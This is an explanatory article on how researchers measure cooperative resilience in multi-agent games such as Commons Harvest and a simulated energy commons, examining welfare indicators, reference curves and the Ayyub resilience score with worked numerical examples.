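# Cooperative resilience: measuring how groups of agents recover from shocks, and how this differs from collective payoff

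## Shared resources, shocks and the meaning of resilience

Cooperative resilience is the ability of a group of people, machines or both to maintain its shared welfare and restore it after a disruption. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied it mainly in Commons Harvest, a simple video game in which several players pick apples from shared trees in an orchard. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain on the tree, but if the players strip a tree bare, it never bears apples again.

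Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built an early version of the apple-harvesting game for software players. It stayed close to real-time games that behavioural scientists had already tried with human volunteers. Most later work uses the version in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player test environments introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a common layout in which seven players share four large and two small patches of apples (other papers call a patch a tree). The chance that a picked apple regrows is proportional to the number left in its patch. Players can also fire a beam at each other. In the 2017 version, a hit removes the target from the game for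 25 steps, so a group can use the beam to keep a greedy picker away from a patch with few apples left.

### Why the orchard is a dilemma

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if everyone does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that picking a certain apple in the orchard now gives the picker one apple but prevents three apples of later growth, which the seven players would have shared equally. The picker gains 1 and loses 3/7, but the group as a whole ends up two apples worse off. If all seven players each pick one such apple, everybody gains 1 and loses 3. Perolat and colleagues give the general rule from economic theory: people go on harvesting as long as their own share of the added loss is smaller than their added gain. A single player cannot avoid this outcome by holding back, because the others will take the apples that player leaves.

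The conflict is sharpest at the last apple on a tree. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which uses a close variant of the game, calls such apples "endangered apples". A group that leaves them alone can harvest for ever, but the benefit comes only after a period of regrowth, and only if every player abstains, while eating one brings an immediate reward. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) explained the rule about bare trees to human players before the game. They still told each player to collect as many apples as possible, so no player was specifically responsible for looking after the trees.

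### Counting apples

Researchers call the players agents, especially when the players are programs. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into a move. In the orchard each apple brings its picker a reward of 1, and an episode is one run of the game, often 1,000 steps or somewhat more, after which the orchard resets. Collective payoff is the sum of the rewards that all members of the group collect over an episode:

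$$\text{collective payoff} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, in a group of $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps.

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by moving more or less at random and, over many episodes, shifts its policy towards actions that have brought it more reward. A language-model agent usually gets no such training in the game. Software describes its surroundings in text, and a model such as GPT-4 uses the general knowledge it already has to choose the next move.

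Perolat and colleagues trained twelve reinforcement-learning agents together in the orchard. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they bumped into. The trees stayed full, and the payoff was close to the highest the group would ever reach. Then the agents got better at harvesting, and after about 900 episodes they were picking too fast for the trees to recover. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly. A recording from that period shows no apples left about 500 steps into the episode.

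Someone following only the running total of apples during such an episode would probably have noticed nothing wrong until late. Picking is fast while the trees are dying, and because no reward in this game is negative, the total cannot fall. It just stops rising. (The agents later found a rough remedy. They learned to shoot each other with the beam, which left fewer of them picking at any one time, and the stock held up again.)

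Real harvests have followed the same course. The ecologist C. S. Holling examined catch records for lake trout in Lake Michigan in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). The catch stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. A parasitic fish, the sea lamprey, had entered the lakes through a new canal, but there were very few lampreys at the time of the collapse. In Holling's reading, decades of heavy fishing had used up the population's margin of safety while the catch still looked fine. He argued that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

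### Two older senses of resilience

The trout had lost resilience in the sense Holling was then trying to define, the capacity to absorb change and persist. He distinguished this from stability, his term for the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Other researchers kept using "resilience" for the speed of return, and Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named the two usages separately. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists being pushed away from its equilibrium and how fast it returns. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime, controlled by different processes.

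An apple tree that holds sixteen apples when full has both engineering and ecological resilience. Its engineering resilience is how quickly it fills up again after someone picks a few apples. Its ecological resilience is the number of apples it can lose and still regrow, which is fifteen when the tree is full and one when only two apples remain. A bare tree is in the other regime, where no apples regrow, so it has no return time. This illustrates the criticism by Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, that return time misses some of the ways a system can fail.

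Holling gave examples of resilience without stability and of stability without resilience. In the forests of eastern Canada, an insect called the spruce budworm is rare for decades, then breaks out and destroys most of the mature fir. Both populations fluctuate widely, yet they have persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s. In the semiarid grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds grazed hard in short bursts, which favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density. The land became more productive in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn it into scrub. A manager who aims for the largest steady yield may therefore be reducing the system's ability to survive a bad year. This argument is about ecosystems and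 may not apply to groups of software agents, but it is the reason to suspect that payoff and resilience might diverge.

### Robustness

People confuse resilience with the related idea of robustness, the ability to keep performing during a disturbance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a city's power grid. A robust grid keeps running despite noisy sensor readings and fluctuating local demand. If an earthquake then causes a large blackout, the share of supply that survives reflects the grid's robustness, while its capacity to stabilise and resume service afterwards is its resilience.

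Li and colleagues apply this to learning agents by changing when the disturbance stops. To test robustness, they let it continue while the agents act. To test resilience, they start the agents in the state the disturbance left behind, with no further disturbance. Some agents recovered well from unfamiliar starting positions but failed under constant noise, while others coped with the noise but could not recover from an unusual state. Li and colleagues also complain that much of the research on multi-agent learning uses "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably.

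In the orchard, an intruder who over-harvests for the whole episode mostly tests robustness, while one who leaves after fifty steps also gives the group a chance to recover.

### The definition of cooperative resilience

In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024; published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025), Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues brought these ideas into cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They surveyed definitions of resilience in ecology, engineering, psychology, economics and network science, and concluded that every definition must specify who is resilient, to what, and by doing what. They define cooperative resilience as the ability of a system of individuals acting collectively "to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when disruptive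 events threaten their joint welfare.

The "who" is the group. One player who comes through a bad patch with plenty of apples does not make the group resilient.

The "to what" is any event, from outside or inside the group, that puts the joint welfare at risk and whose timing or size is uncertain. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried two such shocks in Commons Harvest. In one, apples suddenly vanish, each with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In the other, two bots arrive, harvest without restraint for a while, and then leave. The first shock always leaves at least one apple on each tree, so it can't kill a tree by itself. A tree dies afterwards only if the players pick its last apple, so the experiment tests their restraint as well as their luck.

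The five verbs follow the order of events. Anticipating and preparing happen before the shock, as when a group leaves more apples standing than it needs in case of a bad season. Resisting means continuing to function during the shock, so the definition includes much of what Li and colleagues would call robustness. Recovering means returning to the group's earlier condition. Transforming means that the group ends up in a different configuration, ideally one that handles the next shock better, although Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues allow for neutral or harmful changes.

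Later papers from the same group shortened the list. The 2025 comparison of people and language models drops "prepare". In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) replace "transform" with "adapt", and then describe a group's response in terms of two abilities, absorbing a loss of performance and restoring what was lost.

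### What a recovery curve can show

Those two abilities are also the easiest to see in a recovery curve. To draw one, a researcher picks a quantity that stands for the group's welfare, such as the number of apples on the trees, and plots it through an episode with a shock. The researcher then compares this performance curve with a reference curve, usually from a run without the shock. The performance curve has a shallow or slow fall if the group resists well, and climbs back towards the reference if it recovers well. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues base their score on these two parts of the curve.

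Anticipation and preparation are much harder to infer from the curves. A prepared group should suffer a smaller fall, but a fall can be small for other reasons. The untrained agents of 2017 kept their trees full because they were bad at finding apples, so they would have had a large reserve when a shock came, without any foresight. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that their own reinforcement-learning agents may have developed some implicit ability to anticipate, since apples sometimes ran low during training even though the training contained no shocks. That is possible, but the curves cannot confirm it. A better test might be to warn some groups of a coming shock and not others.

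Researchers can partly measure transformation when shocks come in series, by checking whether the group handles the second shock better than the first. The 2024 method gives a higher score for such an improvement, but the improvement does not necessarily mean that the agents learned anything. A reinforcement-learning agent whose training is over follows the same policy in both shocks, and may do better in the second only because the orchard was in a better state when that shock hit.

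Walker and colleagues use "transform" in a stronger sense, to mean creating a new system when the old one has become untenable. Their example is a part of southeastern Zimbabwe where, after a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate cattle ranches became a few wildlife conservancies that earned their income from tourism and hunting. A performance curve can be misleading in such a case. A curve for cattle would drop to zero and stay there, which would look like total failure even though people had found another way to make a living.

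A single curve shows only the group's response to one shock of one size. Ecological resilience in Holling's sense is about how large a shock the group could survive, so measuring it takes many runs with shocks of increasing size.

### Two groups with the same total

Two hypothetical groups pick apples in identical orchards with six trees each. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and at step 600 a shock removes all but one apple from every tree. Group A has been picking as fast as it can, while Group B picks more slowly and never takes the last apple.

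| Apples collected | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock (600 steps) | 544 | 360 |
| First 100 steps after it | 6 | 10 |
| Last 300 steps | 0 | 180 |
| Collective payoff | 550 | 550 |
| Living trees at the end | 0 | 6 |

After the shock, group A eats the six remaining apples, and the orchard produces no more for the rest of the episode. Group B waits for the apples to grow back and soon returns to its old rate of six apples every ten steps. The two groups have equal collective payoffs, but most people would say that only B cooperated.

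It is less clear whether the comparison needs a measure of resilience, or whether a resilience score reveals anything about cooperation that a careful look at payoff would miss. Over-picking might have left Group A's trees bare by step 700 even without the shock, in which case the shock only made the collapse happen sooner. Counting apples separately before and after step 600 could also have distinguished the groups using payoff alone.

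## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

Groups A and B collected the same number of apples, but one ended with no living trees and the other with six. Whether a resilience score reflects this difference depends on which quantities the researcher chooses to record during the episode and what to compare them with. Both choices require judgement, and the choice of comparison can reverse the ranking of two groups.

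### Four indicators of welfare

A welfare indicator is a quantity tracked over time that represents one aspect of the group's shared welfare. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) used four: apples per head, living trees per head, equality of consumption, and a hunger index.

Apples per head is the number of apples on the trees at a given step, divided by the number of players. It drops immediately when a shock removes apples. Dividing by the number of players makes little difference in practice, because it cancels out when a score compares a group with itself. The later comparison of people and language models just counted the apples. A high value does not always mean a group is doing well, since a group that never picked anything would have full trees but no food.

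The number of living trees behaves differently because it can only fall, since a bare tree never regrows. After losing a tree, the best a group can do is avoid losing more. The shock removes apples but cannot kill a tree by itself, so this is the indicator most closely tied to restraint.

Equality of consumption is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|R_i - R_j\right|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i}$$

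Here $R_i$ is the number of apples player $i$ has eaten so far. The fraction adds up the differences between all pairs of players and scales them by total consumption. For example, if four players have eaten four apples each, every difference is zero and $E$ is 1. If they have instead eaten 8, 4, 4 and 0, the differences add up to 48 (the formula counts each pair twice), the denominator is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128, and $E$ is 0.625. If one player has eaten all sixteen, $E$ is 0.25. In general, the lowest possible value is $1/N$.

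Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues calculate equality ($E$) from cumulative consumption, so it changes slowly. After 500 steps of even sharing, a short period of greedy eating barely changes the totals. In the sample curves from the 2024 study, equality started to fall below its level in the undisturbed runs only some time after the shock. If an orchard dies, nobody eats any more, so the totals stop changing and $E$ stays at its last value for the rest of the episode. A group that destroys its food supply can therefore keep a perfect equality score if its members ate equal amounts.

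The hunger index covers some of what equality misses. It is based on how long each player goes between meals, so it worsens when food runs out, even if it runs out for everybody. It can also worsen while there are plenty of apples, for example if some players keep others away from the trees.

### Pointing every indicator the same way

The score divides an indicator's value in the disturbed run by its value in the reference. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues read a ratio below 1 as worse than expected and a ratio above 1 as better, so every indicator has to rise when welfare rises. The raw delay between meals rises when welfare falls. If players normally eat every 10 steps and a shock stretches this to 20, the ratio is 2, and the group would appear twice as well off. The 2025 study therefore uses "satiation" instead of hunger.

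Turning an indicator round is less innocent than it looks. One could define satiation as 1 divided by the delay, in which case the change from 10 steps to 20 gives a ratio of 0.5. One could also define it as 1 minus the delay as a fraction of, say, 100 steps. The value then goes from 0.9 to 0.8, and the ratio is 0.89. Both versions rise with welfare and both describe the same event, but the first makes it look like a disaster and the second like a minor setback. Ratios only mean something relative to a zero point, and for apples there is a natural one. For satiation somebody has to choose it. (Equality has a related problem, since it can't fall below $1/N$, and a group of two can never score less than 0.5.)

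The claim that a higher value always means greater welfare is also an assumption. In the 2025 study, a bot over-harvested throughout every episode. The equality indicator was slightly lower in groups that could talk, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that these groups had kept the bot away from the apples. If so, equality was lower because the groups were defending their trees.

### From individual curves to a group curve

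Some indicators start out as one curve per player. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues merge them with a function they call $h$:

$$P_j(t) = h\big(P_{1j}(t), \ldots, P_{Nj}(t)\big)$$

where $P_{ij}(t)$ is indicator $j$ for player $i$ at time $t$, and $P_j(t)$ is the curve for the whole group. They apply the same function to the reference curves. For equality, $h$ is the Gini calculation, which takes the players' consumption and returns a single number. Apples and trees need no merging, because they belong to the orchard and not to any one player.

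The 2024 method leaves the form of $h$ open so that researchers can suit it to the context. The choice matters for measures such as meal delays. If three players eat every 5 steps and the fourth every 45, the average delay is 15 steps, but the longest is 45. An average lets short delays for some players offset a long delay for another, while a worst-case function judges the group's welfare by its worst-off member. Both are valid, but a researcher who picks one takes a position on what "joint welfare" means.

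### The indicators changed between studies

The 2025 comparison of people and language models kept the tree count. In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) replaced it with each agent's cumulative consumption, which they used alongside apples, the Gini index and hunger. Their main orchard had two agents and one tree, so the tree count could only have been one or zero, which may be why they dropped it. They describe their indicators as one example of a general template and expect other researchers to choose the aspects of welfare that matter in their own settings.

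The replacement matters because cumulative consumption can never fall, so its lowest point after a shock is the moment of the shock. The 2026 method counts everything after the lowest point as recovery, so this indicator leaves no failure phase to measure. The tree count has nearly the opposite problem, since it can show a loss but never a recovery.

Cumulative consumption is also a measure of payoff, since the agents' totals at the end of the episode add up to the collective payoff. A resilience score that includes it will partly agree with payoff by construction, which weakens any later finding that resilience and payoff rise together. Consumption's weight in the score may also depend on group size, because the 2026 study keeps a separate consumption curve for each agent. If each curve enters the final score as a separate indicator, consumption supplies two of the five curves in a group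 of two, and four of the seven in a group of four.

### The four measures of 2017

Several of these indicators have an ancestor in the first study of the apple game. Perolat and colleagues argued that when agents have mixed incentives, no single number can adequately track the state of the group. They used four:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i \qquad P = \frac{1}{T}\left(NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{i,t}\right)$$

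together with equality, for which they used the formula above. (They average all four over many episodes.) Efficiency, $U$, is the collective payoff per step. Sustainability, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, with $t_i$ the average for agent $i$. Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play at any moment, where $I_{i,t}$ is 1 while agent $i$ is out of the game after a hit from the beam and 0 otherwise. With twelve agents and an episode of 1,000 steps, 48 hits of 25 steps each would bring peace down from 12 to 10.8.

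Sustainability already separates Groups A and B. If each group picks evenly within each period and shares the apples evenly, Group A collects its apples at about step 304 on average, because almost all of its harvest comes before the shock. Group B's average is about 486, close to the 500 of a group that harvests steadily throughout. Calculating these averages requires neither a reference curve nor the time of the shock. In the 2017 experiment, sustainability also fell steadily during the early phase of training while efficiency was still near its peak, so the coming collapse was visible in sustainability but not in payoff.

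However, the sustainability measure depends only on when apples are picked. A group that picks one apple every hundred steps scores about the same as a group that picks one every step. The measure also gives a single figure for the whole episode, which is little help in judging how deep a fall was or how long it lasted. The later method replaces it with curves for apples and trees.

None of the later indicators measures peace. When agents in the 2017 study brought their orchard back from collapse by shooting each other, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace declined. Measuring only apples and trees would not distinguish a group that protects its orchard by force from one that protects it by restraint.

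### The reference curve

A researcher needs the reference curve to tell whether twenty apples left after a shock is a bad result or a normal one. In the 2024 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took this curve from the same group playing without the shock, and they stress that the curve is "not necessarily an ideal behavior".

Comparing a group with its own run without the shock isolates the effect of the shock. If Group A was going to strip its trees by step 700 anyway, the difference between its two curves would be fairly small, which correctly reflects how little the shock changed. But over-picking affects both curves, so the comparison doesn't measure it, and a group can look resilient because it was already going to collapse. After step 700 both curves are at zero, and their ratio is undefined.

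Apples regrow at random, so two undisturbed runs of the same group will differ, and a single run would make a poor reference. The 2024 study averaged five episodes for each curve. This smooths out some of the noise, but five is not many when a tree can die in one unlucky episode and survive in another.

The researcher must also decide what counts as undisturbed. In an experiment with both a permanent greedy bot and occasional, sudden losses of apples, the reference run can include the bot or leave it out. The score measures how the group copes with the losses, and also how it copes with the bot if the reference run leaves the bot out.

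### Own and shared references

Giving each group its own reference causes problems when the aim is to compare different groups. In another invented example, a rich group normally has 40 apples on its trees and has 20 after a shock, while a poor group normally has 10 and still has 9. For simplicity, the score here is the number of apples after the shock divided by the reference.

| | Rich group | Poor group |
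|---|---|---|
| Apples without a shock | 40 | 10 |
| Apples after a shock | 20 | 9 |
| Score with own reference | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with a shared reference of 25 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

With own references the poor group is far more resilient. With a shared reference, meaning one common to all the groups, the rich group wins easily. The reason is visible if one splits the shared score into two factors. Let $P$ be the number of apples after the shock, $R$ the group's own undisturbed number and $C$ the common reference:

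$$\frac{P}{C} = \frac{P}{R} \times \frac{R}{C}$$

The first factor is the group's score against its own reference. The second measures how prosperous the group is in ordinary times, regardless of the shock. It is 1.6 for the rich group and 0.4 for the poor one, a difference large enough to reverse their ranking.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues switched to a shared reference when they compared people with language models. Their four kinds of group (people and language models, each with and without communication) behaved differently even without disruptions, so the researchers judged that scores relative to four different baselines would not be comparable. They still accept a system's own reference as valid for measuring resilience as an intrinsic property of that system.

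The shared reference for each indicator is the median of four numbers, one per group. Each group's curve was first averaged over five episodes, and the group's number is the median of that average curve over time. If the four groups had medians of 40, 36, 14 and 10 apples, the reference would be 25, halfway between the middle two. Using medians keeps one extreme group from moving the reference far.

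The result is a constant, so the reference curve is a flat line, but the number of apples in an orchard changes during an episode. The orchard in this study could hold up to 64 apples, and a group that over-picks may start near that number and end with almost none. If an early shock cut such a group's orchard from 64 apples to 32, its score against a flat reference of 25 would be 1.28, which nominally means that it did better than expected. A late shock would give a low score even if it removed very little. The score therefore depends partly on when the shock happens.

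A flat shared reference also has no effect on how groups rank on a single indicator. It divides every group's result by the same number, so the groups rank after the shock in the order of their apple counts. The reference affects the ranking only when the researcher combines several indicators, because it sets the scale of each. It also depends on which groups took part. If a fifth group with a median of 38 joined the four above, the reference would rise from 25 to 36 and every score would fall, even though no group had played differently. Researchers who want to compare new agents with the published results would need to keep the old reference.

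The shared reference may be a reasonable choice for someone deciding which group should run an orchard, since 20 apples are better than 9, but that decision is about overall performance rather than resilience. The people in the 2025 study generally left more apples unpicked than the language models did, so some of their lead in the resilience score may come from having more apples overall, not from recovering better. Reporting both factors would show how much of the lead comes from each.

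### The best path a planner could achieve

Own and shared references both come from what groups actually did. A third option is to calculate what a group could have done. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated energy community. Four copies of the same language model each ran a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. The households shared a reserve that could hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full. Each model was prompted to secure its own supply and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but was not told to cooperate or protect the reserve. The models could not communicate.

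Like an apple tree, the reserve regrows from what is left. Its replenishment in each round is

$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is the amount in the reserve, $K$ its capacity and $r$ the rate of regrowth. This is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. After using their own daytime surplus, the four households still needed 11 kWh per round between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied $r$ so that this need came to 80, 100, 110 or 120 per cent of the largest possible replenishment. In the harshest case the reserve could supply at most 9.17 kWh per round. Leaving wear on the reserve aside, the households could have closed the difference by each giving up about half a kWh of the 3 kWh of demand they were free to switch off.

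The main measure is the reserve gap. For every round, one takes the shortfall of the reserve below the half-full level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level, and then averages over all $T$ rounds:

$$\text{reserve gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max\left(0,\; S^{*}_t - S_t\right)}{S^{*}_t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the reserve at the end of round $t$ and $S^{*}_t$ is half its capacity at that time. If $S^{*}$ is 30 and the reserve closes four rounds at 30, 24, 15 and 0, the shortfalls are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the gap is 0.425. A round that ends above $S^{*}_t$ counts as zero, so a surplus in one round cannot offset a shortfall in another. Draining the reserve also reduces its capacity, which lowers $S^{*}$ and makes the gap slightly too small, so the study reports lost capacity separately.

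The half-full level does not show whether the households could have stayed there and still had enough electricity. The planner, an offline calculation, provides that check. It picks one policy for all four households to maximise service to the whole group, with a penalty for electricity bought from the grid and half that penalty for switched-off demand. For contrast, a second calculation lets each household maximise only its own service. Both use a discount factor, which sets how much later rounds count. At 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60 per cent as much as service now, and at 0.90 for about 35 per cent.

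| Reserve gap when need is this share of peak replenishment | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

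The models' figures are averages over ten runs of 24 rounds. In the harshest condition, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve almost completely. The planner's zeros show that this was avoidable. More surprisingly, the row below shows that purely selfish households would also have preserved the reserve if they cared enough about later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone does not explain the depletion, and that the models behaved like impatient optimisers. They do not claim that the models discount the future in this way, since poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth could produce the same behaviour. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap in the harshest condition from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for the other two models.

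The planner searches only constant policies, in which every household contributes, saves and requests the same fractions in each round, and it varies these fractions in steps of 5 per cent. A planner that reacted to the state of the reserve might do better. The finding that the depletion was avoidable still holds, because it requires only one policy that sustains the reserve. However, these limits and the choice of discount factor would matter if researchers used the planner's path as the reference curve.

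The energy study had constant scarcity and no sudden shock, so its gap measures stewardship more than resilience. The same comparison can also be used to measure resilience. If the planner faces the same shock as the group, losses that nobody could have prevented no longer lower the group's score. Suppose the rich group above has 20 apples some time after the shock, and the best any policy could have reached by then is 22. Its score would be 0.91 instead of 0.5. The score also depends on when the planner takes over. If the planner starts at the beginning of the episode, all groups share the same reference, which again rewards groups for having been prosperous before the shock. If the planner starts at the moment of the shock, with the orchard as the group left it, the score measures only the response, so a group gets no credit for having kept a reserve.

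The main obstacle is computing the path. The energy reserve follows a few known equations, but in the orchard several players with a limited view move around a map where apples regrow at random. Perolat and colleagues could show the optimal harvesting route for one agent alone on a small map, and their trained agent nearly learned it. With seven players and six patches, a researcher would probably have to use the best policy found so far as the reference, which would change whenever someone found a better one.

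## Turning loss and recovery into one score

Once researchers have a performance curve and a reference curve for each welfare indicator, they must reduce all the curves to one score. In their 2024 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues score each indicator's response to each shock, then combine those scores across successive shocks, and finally across indicators. Each step uses simple arithmetic, but its consequences are easy to miss in a published score.

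### The score for a single shock

The formula for one shock comes from engineering. Ayyub (2014) proposed it in *Systems Resilience for Multihazard Environments* for communities and infrastructure exposed to natural disasters. It uses the time of the shock ($t_i$), the time of lowest performance ($t_f$), and the end of the recovery window ($t_r$). The fall lasts $\Delta t_f = t_f - t_i$ and the recovery lasts $\Delta t_r = t_r - t_f$.

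The failure profile $F$ is the area under the performance curve $P(t)$ during the fall, divided by the area under the reference curve $R(t)$ over the same period. The recovery profile $G$ is the same ratio for the recovery:

$$F = \frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt} \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}$$

A profile of 1 means that the group did as well as its reference over that period, and 0.5 means that it did half as well. In a later study for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Ayyub (2019), in *Practical Resilience Metrics for Coastal Infrastructure Features*, treats $F$ as a measure of robustness and redundancy, and $G$ as a measure of resourcefulness and speed. The score weights each profile by the length of its period and counts the time before the shock at full value:

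$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

Suppose the reference is a steady 10 apples. A shock at step 100 starts a fall, in a straight line, to 4 apples at step 150. The stock then climbs in a straight line to 9 apples at step 250, where the window ends. During the fall the orchard holds 7 apples on average, so $F$ is 0.70. During the climb it holds 6.5 on average, so $G$ is 0.65. The score is

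$$J = \frac{100 + 0.70 \times 50 + 0.65 \times 100}{100 + 50 + 100} = \frac{200}{250} = 0.80$$

It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of what the group lost. If time starts at zero, the denominator is just $t_r$, and

$$J = 1 - \frac{(1-F)\,\Delta t_f + (1-G)\,\Delta t_r}{t_r}$$

The group in the example lost 30 per cent of normal performance for 50 steps and 35 per cent for 100 steps. Together, these add up to the same loss as having no apples for 50 steps. That is a fifth of the 250 steps, which leaves a score of 0.80.

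### Credit for calm time

In the rewritten formula, the loss depends only on what happens after the shock, but the divisor is the total time since the start of the episode. This is a problem because a longer calm period before the shock raises the score, even if the group responds in exactly the same way.

| Step at which the shock comes | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the same dip | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

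This makes more sense for the structures Ayyub had in mind. One of his cases is the Minneapolis highway bridge that collapsed in August 2007. Its replacement opened in September 2008, so the crossing carried no traffic for about 13 months. With a closure of that length, $J$ would be 0.97 for a bridge that had stood for 40 years before it fell and 0.82 for one that had stood for five. The difference is reasonable, because a bridge that stands for longer has served its users better. In Ayyub's model, the time to failure is also partly a property of the structure, since it depends on strength and ageing as well as on how often heavy loads arrive.

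In the orchard, the experimenter decides when the shock comes, so the calm time before it provides no information about the group. This does no harm when comparing groups on one indicator under the same schedule, but it matters when schedules differ. In the 2024 experiments, a single shock came at step 250, while in runs with two or three shocks, the first came at step 50.

Ayyub later considered his original formula "complex" and possibly impractical. The 2019 version divides the loss by a fixed planning horizon and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a shock instantly cuts the stock from 10 apples to 4, and the stock climbs steadily back to 10 over the next 100 steps. This loss equals 30 steps of normal performance. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the score is 0.97 whether the shock comes at step 100 or step 800. The original formula, with a window that ends when the group has recovered,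 gives 0.85 for the early shock and 0.97 for the late one.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues get much the same effect in their later work by ending the window at the end of the episode. A dip from which the group fully recovers then gets the same score whenever it happens, but the score for a permanent loss depends on when the shock occurs. If a shock permanently reduces an indicator to zero, both profiles are zero and the score is $t_i/t_r$. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is 0.25 for a shock at step 250 and 0.90 for a shock at step 900, even though the loss is total in both cases.

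In 2026, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues inferred a reward function from episodes of 1,000 steps with a shock at step 500. Under the formula, no indicator could score below 0.5 in those episodes, however badly the agents responded.

The formula also counts the calm period before the shock at full value, however the group was doing. This is roughly right when a group is compared with its own reference, since the two curves should be close until the shock, but it can be badly wrong with a shared reference. If the shared reference is 25 apples, a poor group with 10 apples on its trees is at 40 per cent of the reference before the shock, yet that period still counts at full value. A shared reference therefore lowers a poor group's score only for the period after the shock.

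### Different recoveries with the same score

If the reference is flat, adding $F\,\Delta t_f$ to $G\,\Delta t_r$ gives the total area under the performance curve after the shock, divided by the height of the reference. The lowest point cancels out, so the score no longer depends on how the loss is split between the fall and the recovery. It is the group's average performance relative to the reference, with the calm period counted as 1.

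Very different curves can have the same average. Three hypothetical groups each have a flat reference of 10 apples, a shock at step 100 and a window that ends at step 250.

| Group | Apples after the shock | Apples at step 250 | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 for 50 steps, then 10 for 100 steps | 10 | 0.82 |
| D | 7 for 150 steps | 7 | 0.82 |
| E | A steady fall from 10 to 4 | 4 | 0.82 |

Group C lost all but one of its apples and then recovered completely. Group D lost less but recovered none of it. Group E was still losing apples when the measurement window ended, and its orchard is probably the one that will die.

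Publishing $F$ and $G$ next to the score would identify Group E, which has a failure profile of 0.70 and no recovery phase. It would not separate C from D, because both reach their lowest point at the moment of the shock, so neither has a failure phase, and both have a recovery profile of 0.70. This is likely to be common in the orchard, where the shock removes apples in a single step. If the players then hold back, the stock never falls below its level right after the shock, and only $G$ captures the response. Reporting the depth of the lowest point and the level at the end of the window would tell all three groups apart, and both are easy to report.

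When the reference changes over time, the position of the lowest point does affect the score, though not always for a good reason. Suppose a group has a constant 10 apples for 100 steps after a shock at step 100, while its reference is 20 apples for the first 50 of those steps and 10 for the last 50. Every step ties for the lowest point. If the analyst picks the last step before the reference drops, $F$ is about 0.5, $G$ is about 1 and $J$ is 0.875. If the analyst picks the moment of the shock, the same curves give a $G$ of 0.67 and a $J$ of 0.83. Real curves rarely have exact ties, but they often have several low points of nearly equal depth, and random regrowth may decide which is lowest.

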